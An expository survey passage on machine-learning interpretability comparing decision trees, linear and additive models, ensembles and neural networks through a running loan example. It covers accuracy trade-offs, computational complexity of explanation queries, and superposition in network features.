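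Wentworth thinks that interpretability consists of connecting labels to the world, though he accepts that a graph is not meant to do this itself. When researchers find a unit in a neural network that activates in response to trees, they have learned what the unit corresponds to. A node labelled "tree" in a learned graph needs the same check, because nothing in the calculations makes it track trees. Wentworth concludes that we are no better at this check for graphs than for networks, and even suggests that networks have an advantage, since nobody is tempted to think that they already understand an unlabelled unit.

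A commenter on the post replied that the number of unlabelled parts matters. A graph that needs five unlabelled parameters for a task is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either. Another commenter pointed out that people who use a Bayesian network already know how it calculates. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some large graph, they would count it as great progress, even if they could not tell what the nodes stood for.

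We can test both positions by removing the labels from the loan tree. It then reads "if A, approve; otherwise, if B, refuse; otherwise, if C, refuse; otherwise, approve". We can still see that A overrides everything else and that B and C have the same effect, which would be hard to see in 5,000 unlabelled numbers. But we can no longer judge whether the rule is sensible or tell an applicant what to change. This fits the strong preference for meaningful names that Piltaver and colleagues found.

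The loan tree's inputs are measured, so Wentworth's claim that the labels need the same difficult check does not hold for it. "Guarantor" is a column that a clerk fills in after seeing a signed guarantee. This measurement fixes what the label refers to, and anyone who doubts the label can check how the clerk filled in the column. The clerk can make mistakes, and a missed payment may be a poor guide to someone's character, but training cannot change what the column records.

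Learned intermediate variables may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose the lender adds a yes/no node called "reliable" between the records and the decision, has no data on reliability, and lets training fill in the tables. The node might end up tracking how long someone has been a customer. Which value is called "yes" is also arbitrary, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the tables changes no predictions. Wentworth's argument applies fully to this node, and a model with a billion such nodes would be as hard to interpret as a neural network. One of the commenters therefore attributed the difference between graphical models and neural networks to learning. People usually choose the variables in published graphs by hand, and someone who designed a neural network's weights by hand could give each unit a meaning too.

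### Why forests and boosted trees are hard to read

A *random forest* trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. *Boosting* builds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used boosting programs. With either random forests or boosting, each tree may be small enough to read.

Suppose three trees of one test each vote on the loan. One votes to refuse anyone without a guarantor, another anyone who has missed a payment, and the third anyone with high debt. Under majority voting, the lender refuses applicants with at least two of these three problems, a rule that appears in none of the trees. This rule wrongly refuses the applicant who has a guarantor but has missed a payment and has high debt. If the guarantor tree gets two votes and refusal takes three, all eight decisions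 are right.

The weighted vote is another form of the linear model's point score. When each tree tests only one input, we can add up all the trees that test a given input, such as income, and plot the total as a single curve. This keeps EBMs readable even though training may add thousands of small corrections.

Ensembles are harder to interpret when each tree tests several inputs. A leaf of a boosted tree might subtract 0.03 from the score of applicants under 40 with high income and no missed payments. This number means little by itself because it corrects a total built by other trees. With 500 trees of six levels, explaining one decision means following up to 3,000 tests and adding 500 such numbers. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) says that the behaviour of the whole "emerges from the interaction of many heterogeneous components".

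We could always combine the trees into one by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the last, but the result is usually far too big. Ten trees with eight leaves each, all testing different inputs, have $8^{10}$ possible combinations of leaves, more than a billion. Answering questions about the model exactly also takes more computation.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) rates boosted trees as more interpretable than deep networks because they use the same simple tests as single trees. For example, someone can search all the trees in a 500-tree model for any test of an applicant's postcode. If no tree tests it, the postcode has no direct effect on any decision. But knowing what each test means is not enough to follow how hundreds of trees reach a decision together.

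### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Leo Breiman, who helped invent CART and random forests, wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. In her 2018 paper, Rudin argues that the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, and that high-stakes decisions therefore rarely need a black box.

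Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, and on data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of the three-rule list. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison alone does not show that a short list can match the best machine learning. But Rudin adds that standard learning methods do about equally well on the same problem. She also notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of these long forms will contain an error.

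Readability can improve accuracy too. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expert time, and that a black box is much easier to use when the data are clean and complete.

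A more general argument rests on the Rashomon set of near-optimal models, which *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines as

$$R = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is how much extra loss we will accept. If we accept one error in the eight loan cases, the set includes the tree that tests only for a guarantor.

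*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose that every complex model in the class has a simpler one within a distance $\delta$, so that their predictions are close. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and every model within $\delta$ of it, then it also contains the simpler one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends this by counting the regions of this kind that fit in the set without overlapping. If four fit, the set contains at least four simple models.

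In her 2025 paper, Rudin explains why she expects large Rashomon sets in fields such as lending and criminal justice. Outcomes there are noisy, since two people with identical records may behave differently. Noise makes complex models generalize poorly, so analysts have to use simpler ones, and more of these look about equally good. They can be hard to tell apart. If a model is right 80% of the time and the lender tests it on 500 applicants, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. A one-point difference between two models would be hard to distinguish from chance without a more sensitive comparison.

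The argument has limits, some of which Rudin states herself. It requires enough noise and a simple class that can approximate the complex one. "Simpler" in the theorem also need not mean readable. A polynomial of degree 20 is simpler than one of degree 30, but neither is readable. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, and the search may be NP-hard. It makes the search more promising, but only testing can establish whether a readable model matches a black box on a particular dataset.

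### Benchmarks on tabular data

Single trees usually lose some accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases. Single trees scored below both XGBoost and an ordinary neural network on all seven, trailing XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.19. Optimal trees may not close the gap. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, GOSDT's optimal trees were smaller than greedy ones but slightly less accurate.

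Additive models come closer. In that study, which compared only interpretable methods, EBMs were the most accurate on numeric prediction, while single trees were in the lowest of three groups. EBMs also led slightly in classification, though the ranking of the other methods varied greatly between datasets. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven additive models against five black boxes, including XGBoost, on 20 datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the additive models' accuracy in that test as competitive. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and concluded that using an additive model reduces accuracy modestly on many tabular problems. Additive models did particularly well on smaller datasets.

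The average combines very different results on different problems. In *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024), an additive model ranked credit applicants slightly better than XGBoost (0.804 against 0.793, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but its typical error on bicycle rentals was twice XGBoost's. Credit outcomes are plausibly one of Rudin's noisy problems. Bicycle rentals probably depend more on interactions, such as the hour of the day combined with whether people are at work, which a model with one curve per input cannot represent.

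Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a model that includes a term for every pair of inputs, which makes it much harder to read than a plain GAM. Across 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for numeric prediction and 7th of 32 for classification. They then removed whole regions from the training data and tested the model on those regions. Its accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets compared, although two datasets account for over half of the average difference.

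Neural networks have recently become much better at making predictions from tables. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when the researchers tuned them and combined several versions. On small datasets, *tabular foundation models* did best. These networks are trained in advance on many tables, then take the examples in a new table as input and make predictions without further training.

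Their lead has since grown. *TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, reproduces TabArena's October 2026 rankings of 99 methods. Google's foundation model TabFM ranks sixth with 1,781 points, LightGBM 25th with 1,410, and XGBoost 36th with 1,359. On this scale, TabFM should beat LightGBM in about nine out of ten comparisons. These results count against Rudin's 2025 remark that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

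But the Rashomon argument is about the size of the margins, and a method can win nine times out of ten by tiny ones. The rankings also include how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset, which averages 6.6% for TabFM and 17.1% for LightGBM. The gap is therefore real on average, but a lender still has to measure it on its own data. One of Rudin's 2018 proposals would help by requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

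### Images and text

Rudin agrees that complex neural networks dominate for images and text. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* points out that trees are at a disadvantage when datasets are very large and the inputs are poorly defined, because they test one input at a time. An additive model of a photograph, with one curve per pixel, would have the same problem.

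For these fields, Rudin therefore argues only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a neural network without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites image networks that classify by comparison with known cases and match the accuracy of unconstrained networks. People can read these comparisons, but learned weights still determine which images the network treats as alike.

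## The computational cost of questions about each model class

How readable a model seems depends on the reader and on how its inputs are labelled. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a comparison that does not depend on the reader. They work out how much computation it takes to answer an *explainability query*, which is a precise question about a model's decision. If the query is easier to answer for one class of models than for another, they count the first class as more interpretable for that query.

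### Four questions about a refused applicant

Take an applicant with a missed payment, low debt and no guarantor, whom the lender refuses.

| Query | Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | How few inputs can we change to reverse the decision? | One: clear the missed payment, or add a guarantor |
| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are? | "Missed payment, no guarantor" |
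| Check sufficient reason | Does a given set of facts guarantee the decision? | "No guarantor" alone does not, because a clean record would lead to approval |
| Count completions | If we fix some facts and let the rest vary, how many cases get a particular decision? | With only the missed payment fixed, two of the four cases end in refusal |

In symbols, a set of inputs $S$ is a sufficient reason for the decision on $x$ if

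$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ takes the inputs in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$.

We can answer all four questions by looking through the table of eight loan cases. With 40 yes/no inputs, the table would have about a trillion cases, so a computer would need a faster method than checking every case. Whether one exists depends on the form of the model.

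### Complexity classes

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model itself. The class *P* contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square of the input size.

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether three changes to the input can reverse a network's decision is an NP problem, because running the network once on the changed input checks a proposed set of changes. A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has such a proof. Whether lacking a guarantor always leads to refusal is a coNP problem, because one approved applicant without a guarantor proves that the answer is "no".

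The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems where checking a guessed answer is itself a coNP problem. For example, to show that some set of five facts is a sufficient reason for a decision, we have to identify the set and then show that no combination of the other facts changes the decision. *#P* contains problems that count solutions, such as how many cases a model approves.

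A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, and that $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P are harder still, but nobody has proved either belief. Rankings of models by this method depend on these beliefs.

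### Results for trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compare three classes of model. *Free binary decision diagrams* are like decision trees except that branches may merge, and no path tests the same input twice. Every decision tree on yes/no inputs can be written this way, but a diagram can be much smaller than the equivalent tree. The rule about ten pairs of facts, which needed 2,046 tests as a tree, needs only 20 as a diagram. *Perceptrons* are linear models with a threshold, and *multilayer perceptrons* are layered ReLU networks.

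| Query | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

All four queries are harder for networks than for the diagrams, and three of the four are harder for networks than for perceptrons. This agrees with the common opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable.

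To find the fewest changes that would reverse a tree's decision, we can work up from the leaves, giving each leaf and test a number. Each leaf with the opposite decision gets 0, and each leaf with the same decision gets infinity. At each test, we add 1 to the number for the branch that the applicant doesn't follow, then take the smaller of the two branches' numbers. For our refused applicant, the debt test gets 0, because low debt leads to approval. The payment test gets 1, for clearing the missed payment. The guarantor test also gets 1, because the applicant could either add a guarantor or clear the missed payment. This method needs only a single pass through the tree, even if there are thousands of leaves.

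In a linear model, we can sort the inputs by how strongly they support the decision. The applicant scores 1 in the point system, just enough for refusal. Having no guarantor supports refusal by two points and the missed payment by one, while low debt counts against refusal. Changing the inputs in this order lowers the score as fast as possible, so one change is enough to reverse the decision. The same order gives the smallest sufficient reason, which consists of having no guarantor and the missed payment. If we hold only the first constant, the score can still fall to 0, but if we hold both constant, it never falls below 1.

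### Why minimum change is hard for networks

Suppose a city wants to post guards at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Deciding whether a given number of guards is enough is called the *vertex cover* problem, and it is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any instance of this problem into a neural network.

A simplified version of their network has one input per corner, which is 1 if there is a guard and 0 otherwise, and one ReLU unit per street. For a street between corners $u$ and $v$, the unit computes

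$$h_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_u - x_v)$$

Each unit's activation is 1 if both corners of its street are empty and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if the activations add up to 0, which means that every street has a guard.

With no guards, the network outputs "no". The minimum number of inputs we can change to get a "yes" equals the minimum number of guards the city needs. Three corners joined in a triangle, for example, need two guards. A fast way to find the minimum change for every network would therefore let us quickly solve the guard problem for every city, and every other problem in NP.

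Every unit in this network has an obvious meaning, and only one layer separates the input from the output. The query is hard because the streets share corners, so choosing the guards for one street affects others. A network can therefore be easy to read and still belong to a class for which the query is hard.

Shallow and deep networks fall into the same classes in the table because a few layers are enough to make the queries hard. Barceló and colleagues separate them with *parameterized complexity*, which also measures how the work grows with a chosen quantity, here the number of changes allowed. If we limit the number of digits in the weights and accept a further unproved assumption, minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The theorem does not show a difference in difficulty between networks whose depths differ by only a layer or two.

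### The smallest reason in a tree

Minimum sufficient reason is the only one of the four queries that is hard for the diagrams, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. In Izza and colleagues' experiments, a computer removed all the redundant tests from a tree's paths in seconds. The two results are consistent because Izza and colleagues' method stops when it can't remove any more conditions, and the reason it finds isn't always the shortest.

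An applicant has a guarantor, no missed payments and low debt. Having no missed payments and low debt together guarantees approval, but neither is enough alone. Having a guarantor is a shorter reason, since it guarantees approval by itself. If we start with all three facts and drop the guarantor first, we end up with the longer reason.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the shortest reason for a decision is manageable if that reason is small, because a computer can try every small set of facts. With 30 inputs, there are 4,525 sets of one, two or three facts, and checking each one against a tree is quick. A reason with 15 facts would be harder to find, but few people would want to read it.

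Whether trees or linear models are easier to analyze depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of an input's feature values that guarantees its prediction is easier for linear models, but counting the inputs that receive a given prediction is easier for trees. Since the leaves of a tree don't overlap, we can count the inputs in each leaf with that prediction and add them up. In a linear model, counting the inputs that reach the threshold is equivalent to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit.

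This disadvantage is smaller than it appears in the table. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the point scores people use in practice, a computer can quickly count how many cases produce each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for any linear model, but probably not for networks.

Questions about rule lists and rule sets are harder to answer than questions about trees. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that even finding a reason for a decision with no unnecessary conditions is computationally hard for them, including when every rule is short. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debt and a missed payment, and also anyone with high debt and no missed payment. High debt alone guarantees refusal, but we have to combine the two rules to see this. With many overlapping rules, there may be a huge number of combinations to check.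 In a tree, we only need to check whether the known facts are compatible with any leaf that has the opposite decision. The queries are also manageable for rule lists with few rules.

### One decision or the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends these queries to the whole model. It defines a *global sufficient reason* as a set of inputs whose values determine the decision in every case. For the loan rule, this set contains all three inputs, because each changes the decision for some applicant. If the lender also recorded shoe size, which the rule doesn't use, the smallest global sufficient reason would leave it out.

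| Smallest sufficient reason | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Free binary decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptrons | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |

For both trees and networks, finding the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the model's output is easier for the whole model than for a single decision. A single decision can have exponentially many such sets from which no input can be removed, and we may have to search through them to find the smallest. The whole model has only one, which contains exactly the inputs that matter in at least one case, so we can find it by removing unnecessary inputs in any order.

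For linear models the order is reversed, because a weight can be positive without ever affecting a decision. For example, a model might give 10 points for A, 20 for B and 1 for C. With a threshold of 15, C never matters, since A and B together give 0, 10, 20 or 30 points and adding 1 never moves the total across the threshold. With a threshold of 11, C decides every case that has A but not B. When there are many inputs, finding out whether any combination falls just short of the threshold is computationally hard.

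A regulator might want to know, for example, whether an applicant's sex can ever change a lender's decision. A computer can answer this in polynomial time for a tree, but the question is coNP-complete for linear models and neural networks. Bassan and colleagues point out that programs for verifying neural networks can find the global reason with a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs, though each check may take a long time.

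A global reason lists the inputs that a model uses but does not explain how the model uses them. The table therefore does not show that people can understand a whole network more easily than one of its decisions.

### Ensembles

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that all four queries are as hard for forests and boosted trees as for neural networks. Checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete, the minimum-change query NP-complete, the smallest-reason query $\Sigma_2^p$-complete and counting #P-complete. Computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, takes polynomial time for one tree but is #P-hard for an ensemble.

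Turning the guard problem into a forest shows why. For each street, we build a tree that tests its two corners and votes "yes" if either has a guard. For $m$ streets, we add $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". A "yes" majority then requires a "yes" from every street's tree, so the forest gives the same answers as the network. None of its trees has more than two tests, which fits the paper's general result that keeping the trees small does not make the queries easy.

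Using fewer trees helps. For any fixed number of trees, checking a reason, finding the minimum change, counting completions and computing Shapley values all take polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for one tree. The algorithms go through combinations of leaves, one from each tree, so $k$ trees of $m$ leaves have up to $m^k$ combinations. Two trees with 64 leaves each have 4,096. Dividing the same 128 leaves among 32 trees gives $4^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. If we also limit the number of leaves per tree, the queries stay tractable as the number of inputs grows, but neither result helps much with a boosted model of 500 trees.

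Linear models lose their advantage much sooner when combined. An ensemble of two is already hard for every query except the smallest sufficient reason, for which the proof of the full $\Sigma_2^p$ difficulty uses five. If one model accepts totals of at least 100 and another accepts totals of at most 100, both accept only a total of exactly 100. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact total is NP-complete. Combining neural networks does not change the complexity class, because an ensemble of networks is itself a larger network.

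### Reasons that usually hold

A sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision in every possible case, which can make it very long. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies reasons that only need to lead to the decision with a chosen minimum probability. For our refused applicant, "no guarantor" leads to refusal in three of the four possible cases, so it is a sufficient reason at a threshold of 75%.

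This relaxed requirement makes the search harder. Finding a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary conditions is NP-hard even for a single tree, because adding a true fact can lower the probability. If we add "low debt" to "no guarantor", the probability of refusal falls from 75% to 50%. A set may therefore contain unnecessary conditions even when removing any single condition takes the probability below the threshold, because removing several at once might bring it back above.

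The problem disappears if we average over all cases. Suppose we know only whether applicants have a guarantor, and all eight loan cases are equally likely. Two random applicants with the same answer get the same decision about 81% of the time. Knowing more inputs never lowers this average. Bassan and colleagues use this to find, in polynomial time, global probabilistic reasons with no unnecessary inputs. Their results cover trees with independent inputs and any model on a fixed dataset. The second result includes neural networks because the algorithm only needs to run the network on the dataset's examples. Its guarantee applies only to those examples, and the network may behave differently on others.

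### Limits of the complexity measure

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common opinion. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and they list several limitations.

These results concern worst cases. "NP-complete for networks" means that no known method is fast for every network, but a particular network may be easy to analyze, as one for the loan rule would be. The results also assume yes/no inputs, though the 2024 and 2025 papers report that many of their results extend to numeric inputs.

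The ranking also depends on the choice of queries. *Minimum change required* is one way to ask how a decision might have been different. *ExplAIner* (2026), a query language for classification models, also includes *maximum change allowed*, because minimum change alone may not explain some decisions.

More seriously, the method measures work relative to the size of the model. A rule with 50 pairs of facts fits in a network with 50 units between input and output, but a tree for it needs at least $2^{50}$ leaves, about a quadrillion. Minimum change is in P for trees, but that doesn't help if the tree is too large to store. The results favour trees only when a reasonably small tree can represent the rule.

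Finally, the definition does not depend on whether people understand the model. Replacing "guarantor" with a random string would make the model harder for people to read but would not change any entry in the tables. A computer can also tell a refused applicant which fact to change without anyone understanding the model. The queries are about inputs and outputs, so a tree and a network that compute the same rule give the same answers, and only the amount of computation needed to find them depends on how the model works inside.

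### Counting parts

A simpler way to compare models is to count their parts. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) define *decision complexity* in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* as the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. In practice, they count every test and leaf of a tree, the coefficients of a linear model, and the connections in a neural network. The loan tree scores 7, and the loan point system scores 3, or 4 if we include the threshold.

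They calculated this for models trained on three standard datasets: COMPAS, on reoffending; Adult, on income; and German, on credit.

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree with three levels of tests | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| CART tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

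The count is useful as a warning that a tree can have more parts than a network, as the CART tree does on two of the three datasets. Jo and colleagues still rate the tree as easier for a person to simulate, and they give the network the lowest rating for simulation. They describe the tree's interpretable scope as global and say the network has none.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting the whole tree, even though each case follows only one path. By contrast, calculating the network's output in full for one person in the Adult data uses all 1,300 connections. The count also treats a test on a known input and a connection to an unlabelled unit as equally hard to understand.

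## Why the weights of a trained neural network are hard to read

A count of connections doesn't tell us whether a person can read them. The loan rule fits in a network so small that every unit has a plain meaning:

$$r_1 = \text{missed} + \text{debt}, \qquad r_2 = \text{guarantor}, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 - 2r_2)$$

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the lender refuses anyone whose $h$ is at least 0.5. The first middle unit, $r_1$, counts the applicant's problems, and the second, $r_2$, records whether the applicant has a guarantor. The value $r_1 - 2r_2$ is the applicant's total in the earlier point system, so anyone who can follow that system can follow this network.

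### The same rule with mixed units

We can replace the two middle units with their sum and their difference, and change the next weights to match:

$$r_1' = r_1 + r_2, \qquad r_2' = r_1 - r_2, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5\,r_1' + 1.5\,r_2')$$

Since $-0.5(r_1 + r_2) + 1.5(r_1 - r_2) = r_1 - 2r_2$, the value of $h$ is the same as before for every applicant.

| Missed payment | High debt | Guarantor | $r_1,\ r_2$ | $r_1',\ r_2'$ | $h$ | Decision |
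|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | **refuse** |
| no | yes | yes | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | **refuse** |
| yes | no | yes | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | **refuse** |
| yes | yes | yes | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 | approve |

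Neither of the new units stands for one thing. For example, $r_1'$ is 2 for an applicant with both problems and no guarantor, whom the lender refuses, and also for an applicant with one problem and a guarantor, who gets the loan. The individual weights are misleading too. A missed payment raises $r_1'$, which has a weight of −0.5 in $h$, so someone who looked only at this path would conclude that missed payments help an applicant. The path through $r_2'$ adds 1.5, so the total effect is 1, as in the readable version. Adding up the paths is easy with two middle units, but nobody can do it by eye with thousands.

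*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that for any layer whose activations pass straight to the next set of weights, we can apply an invertible matrix $M$ to the layer and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. There are infinitely many choices of $M$, but if each unit starts with one meaning, only those that reorder or rescale the units keep it that way. All these versions of the model have the same loss, so fitting the training examples does not favor the readable one.

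A ReLU on each middle unit would usually prevent this kind of mixing, because it acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues expect layers with a ReLU to tend somewhat to line up their units with meaningful properties, though the units often don't line up this way. In a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, the main channel between layers has no such function. This channel, the *residual stream*, is a list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

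Even with a ReLU on every unit, different weights can produce the same function. We can reorder the units of a layer, which gives 3,628,800 versions of a layer with ten units. We can also rescale a unit, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which the function determines the weights except for these two changes. Some networks allow other changes that preserve the function, and according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), it was not known how often this happens.

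Reordering and rescaling units doesn't make a network much harder to read, since each unit still responds to the same inputs. Trees also have equivalent versions, such as the loan tree with its second and third tests swapped, and every version consists of tests on named inputs. A small network can be as readable as a tree, but we can't tell whether a network's units mean anything just from knowing that it computes the loan rule.

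### Units that respond to unrelated things

Nobody knows in advance what the units in a trained network stand for, so researchers look at which inputs activate them. Some units in image networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues report that units with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

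Mixing is one possible cause. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually think of it as a direction. If a layer has two units, their activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and a feature's direction is the way the point moves when the feature is present. In the mixed loan network, each additional problem moves the point by (1, 1) and a guarantor moves it by (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so we can recover each feature exactly. For instance, the number of problems is $(r_1' + r_2')/2$.

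Another possible cause is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as requiring that the directions overlap and that some method can still recover the features to a stated accuracy. By this definition, the mixed loan network is polysemantic but not in superposition.

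### Three features in two dimensions

The loan network stores only the number of problems, because the decision needs nothing more. Suppose instead that later layers need three separate features, A, B and C, and the layer has only two units. We can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer stores the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, we multiply each stored activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, add the results, and apply a ReLU.

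| Features present | Stored activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, its overlap with the other two produces negative readings, which the ReLU removes, so the result is exactly right. With two features present, the readings are half as strong as they should be. With all three, the directions cancel out. Shi and colleagues, who use the same arrangement, note that no decoder can distinguish this case from one with no features present.

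This arrangement works well when features rarely occur together. If each is present independently in one case in 100, two or more occur together in about three cases in 10,000, whereas giving A and B a unit each and dropping C would lose C in one case in 100. But if each feature were present half the time, the shared arrangement would give wrong readings in half the cases.

The units are hard for a person to interpret because neither has a single meaning. The first responds to all three features and the second to both B and C. Changing a weight applied to the first unit's output therefore changes the effect of all three features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that some overlaps reflect real relationships in the data and are not just a side effect of limited space, as when a network keeps "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a shared plane.

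### The toy models of 2022

Earlier researchers had suspected that networks store features this way, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Here each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the true features and could choose how often each occurred and how heavily to penalize errors on it.

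In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

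Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two terms in the loss. Representing another feature lowers the loss, while its overlap with existing features raises it. If only one feature is present, a negative overlap does not raise the loss, because the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias can remove small positive overlaps too. A large layer also has far more room for features than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

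Their networks had at most a few dozen units in the main examples, and the data were artificial. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Evidence since 2022

Some of the later evidence comes from language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) interprets its experiments as evidence of superposition in early layers. Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models must distinguish tens of thousands of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that make up text, using at most a few thousand dimensions. The final set of weights, which scores every possible next token, still represented the rarer tokens. The average squared overlap between token directions was roughly one divided by the number of dimensions, as the researchers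 had predicted.

This is good evidence of superposition in the final weights, if we accept tokens as the features. It is weaker evidence about the intermediate layers, where the features are unknown. Shi and colleagues point out that the study did not measure those layers.

Polysemantic units are weaker evidence of superposition than they first seemed. Shi and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which Lecomte and colleagues gave networks enough units for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights still sometimes put several features on one unit, and training could leave them there. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random mixture of units form a coherent pattern about as often as the top inputs for a single trained unit. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather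 than other causes.

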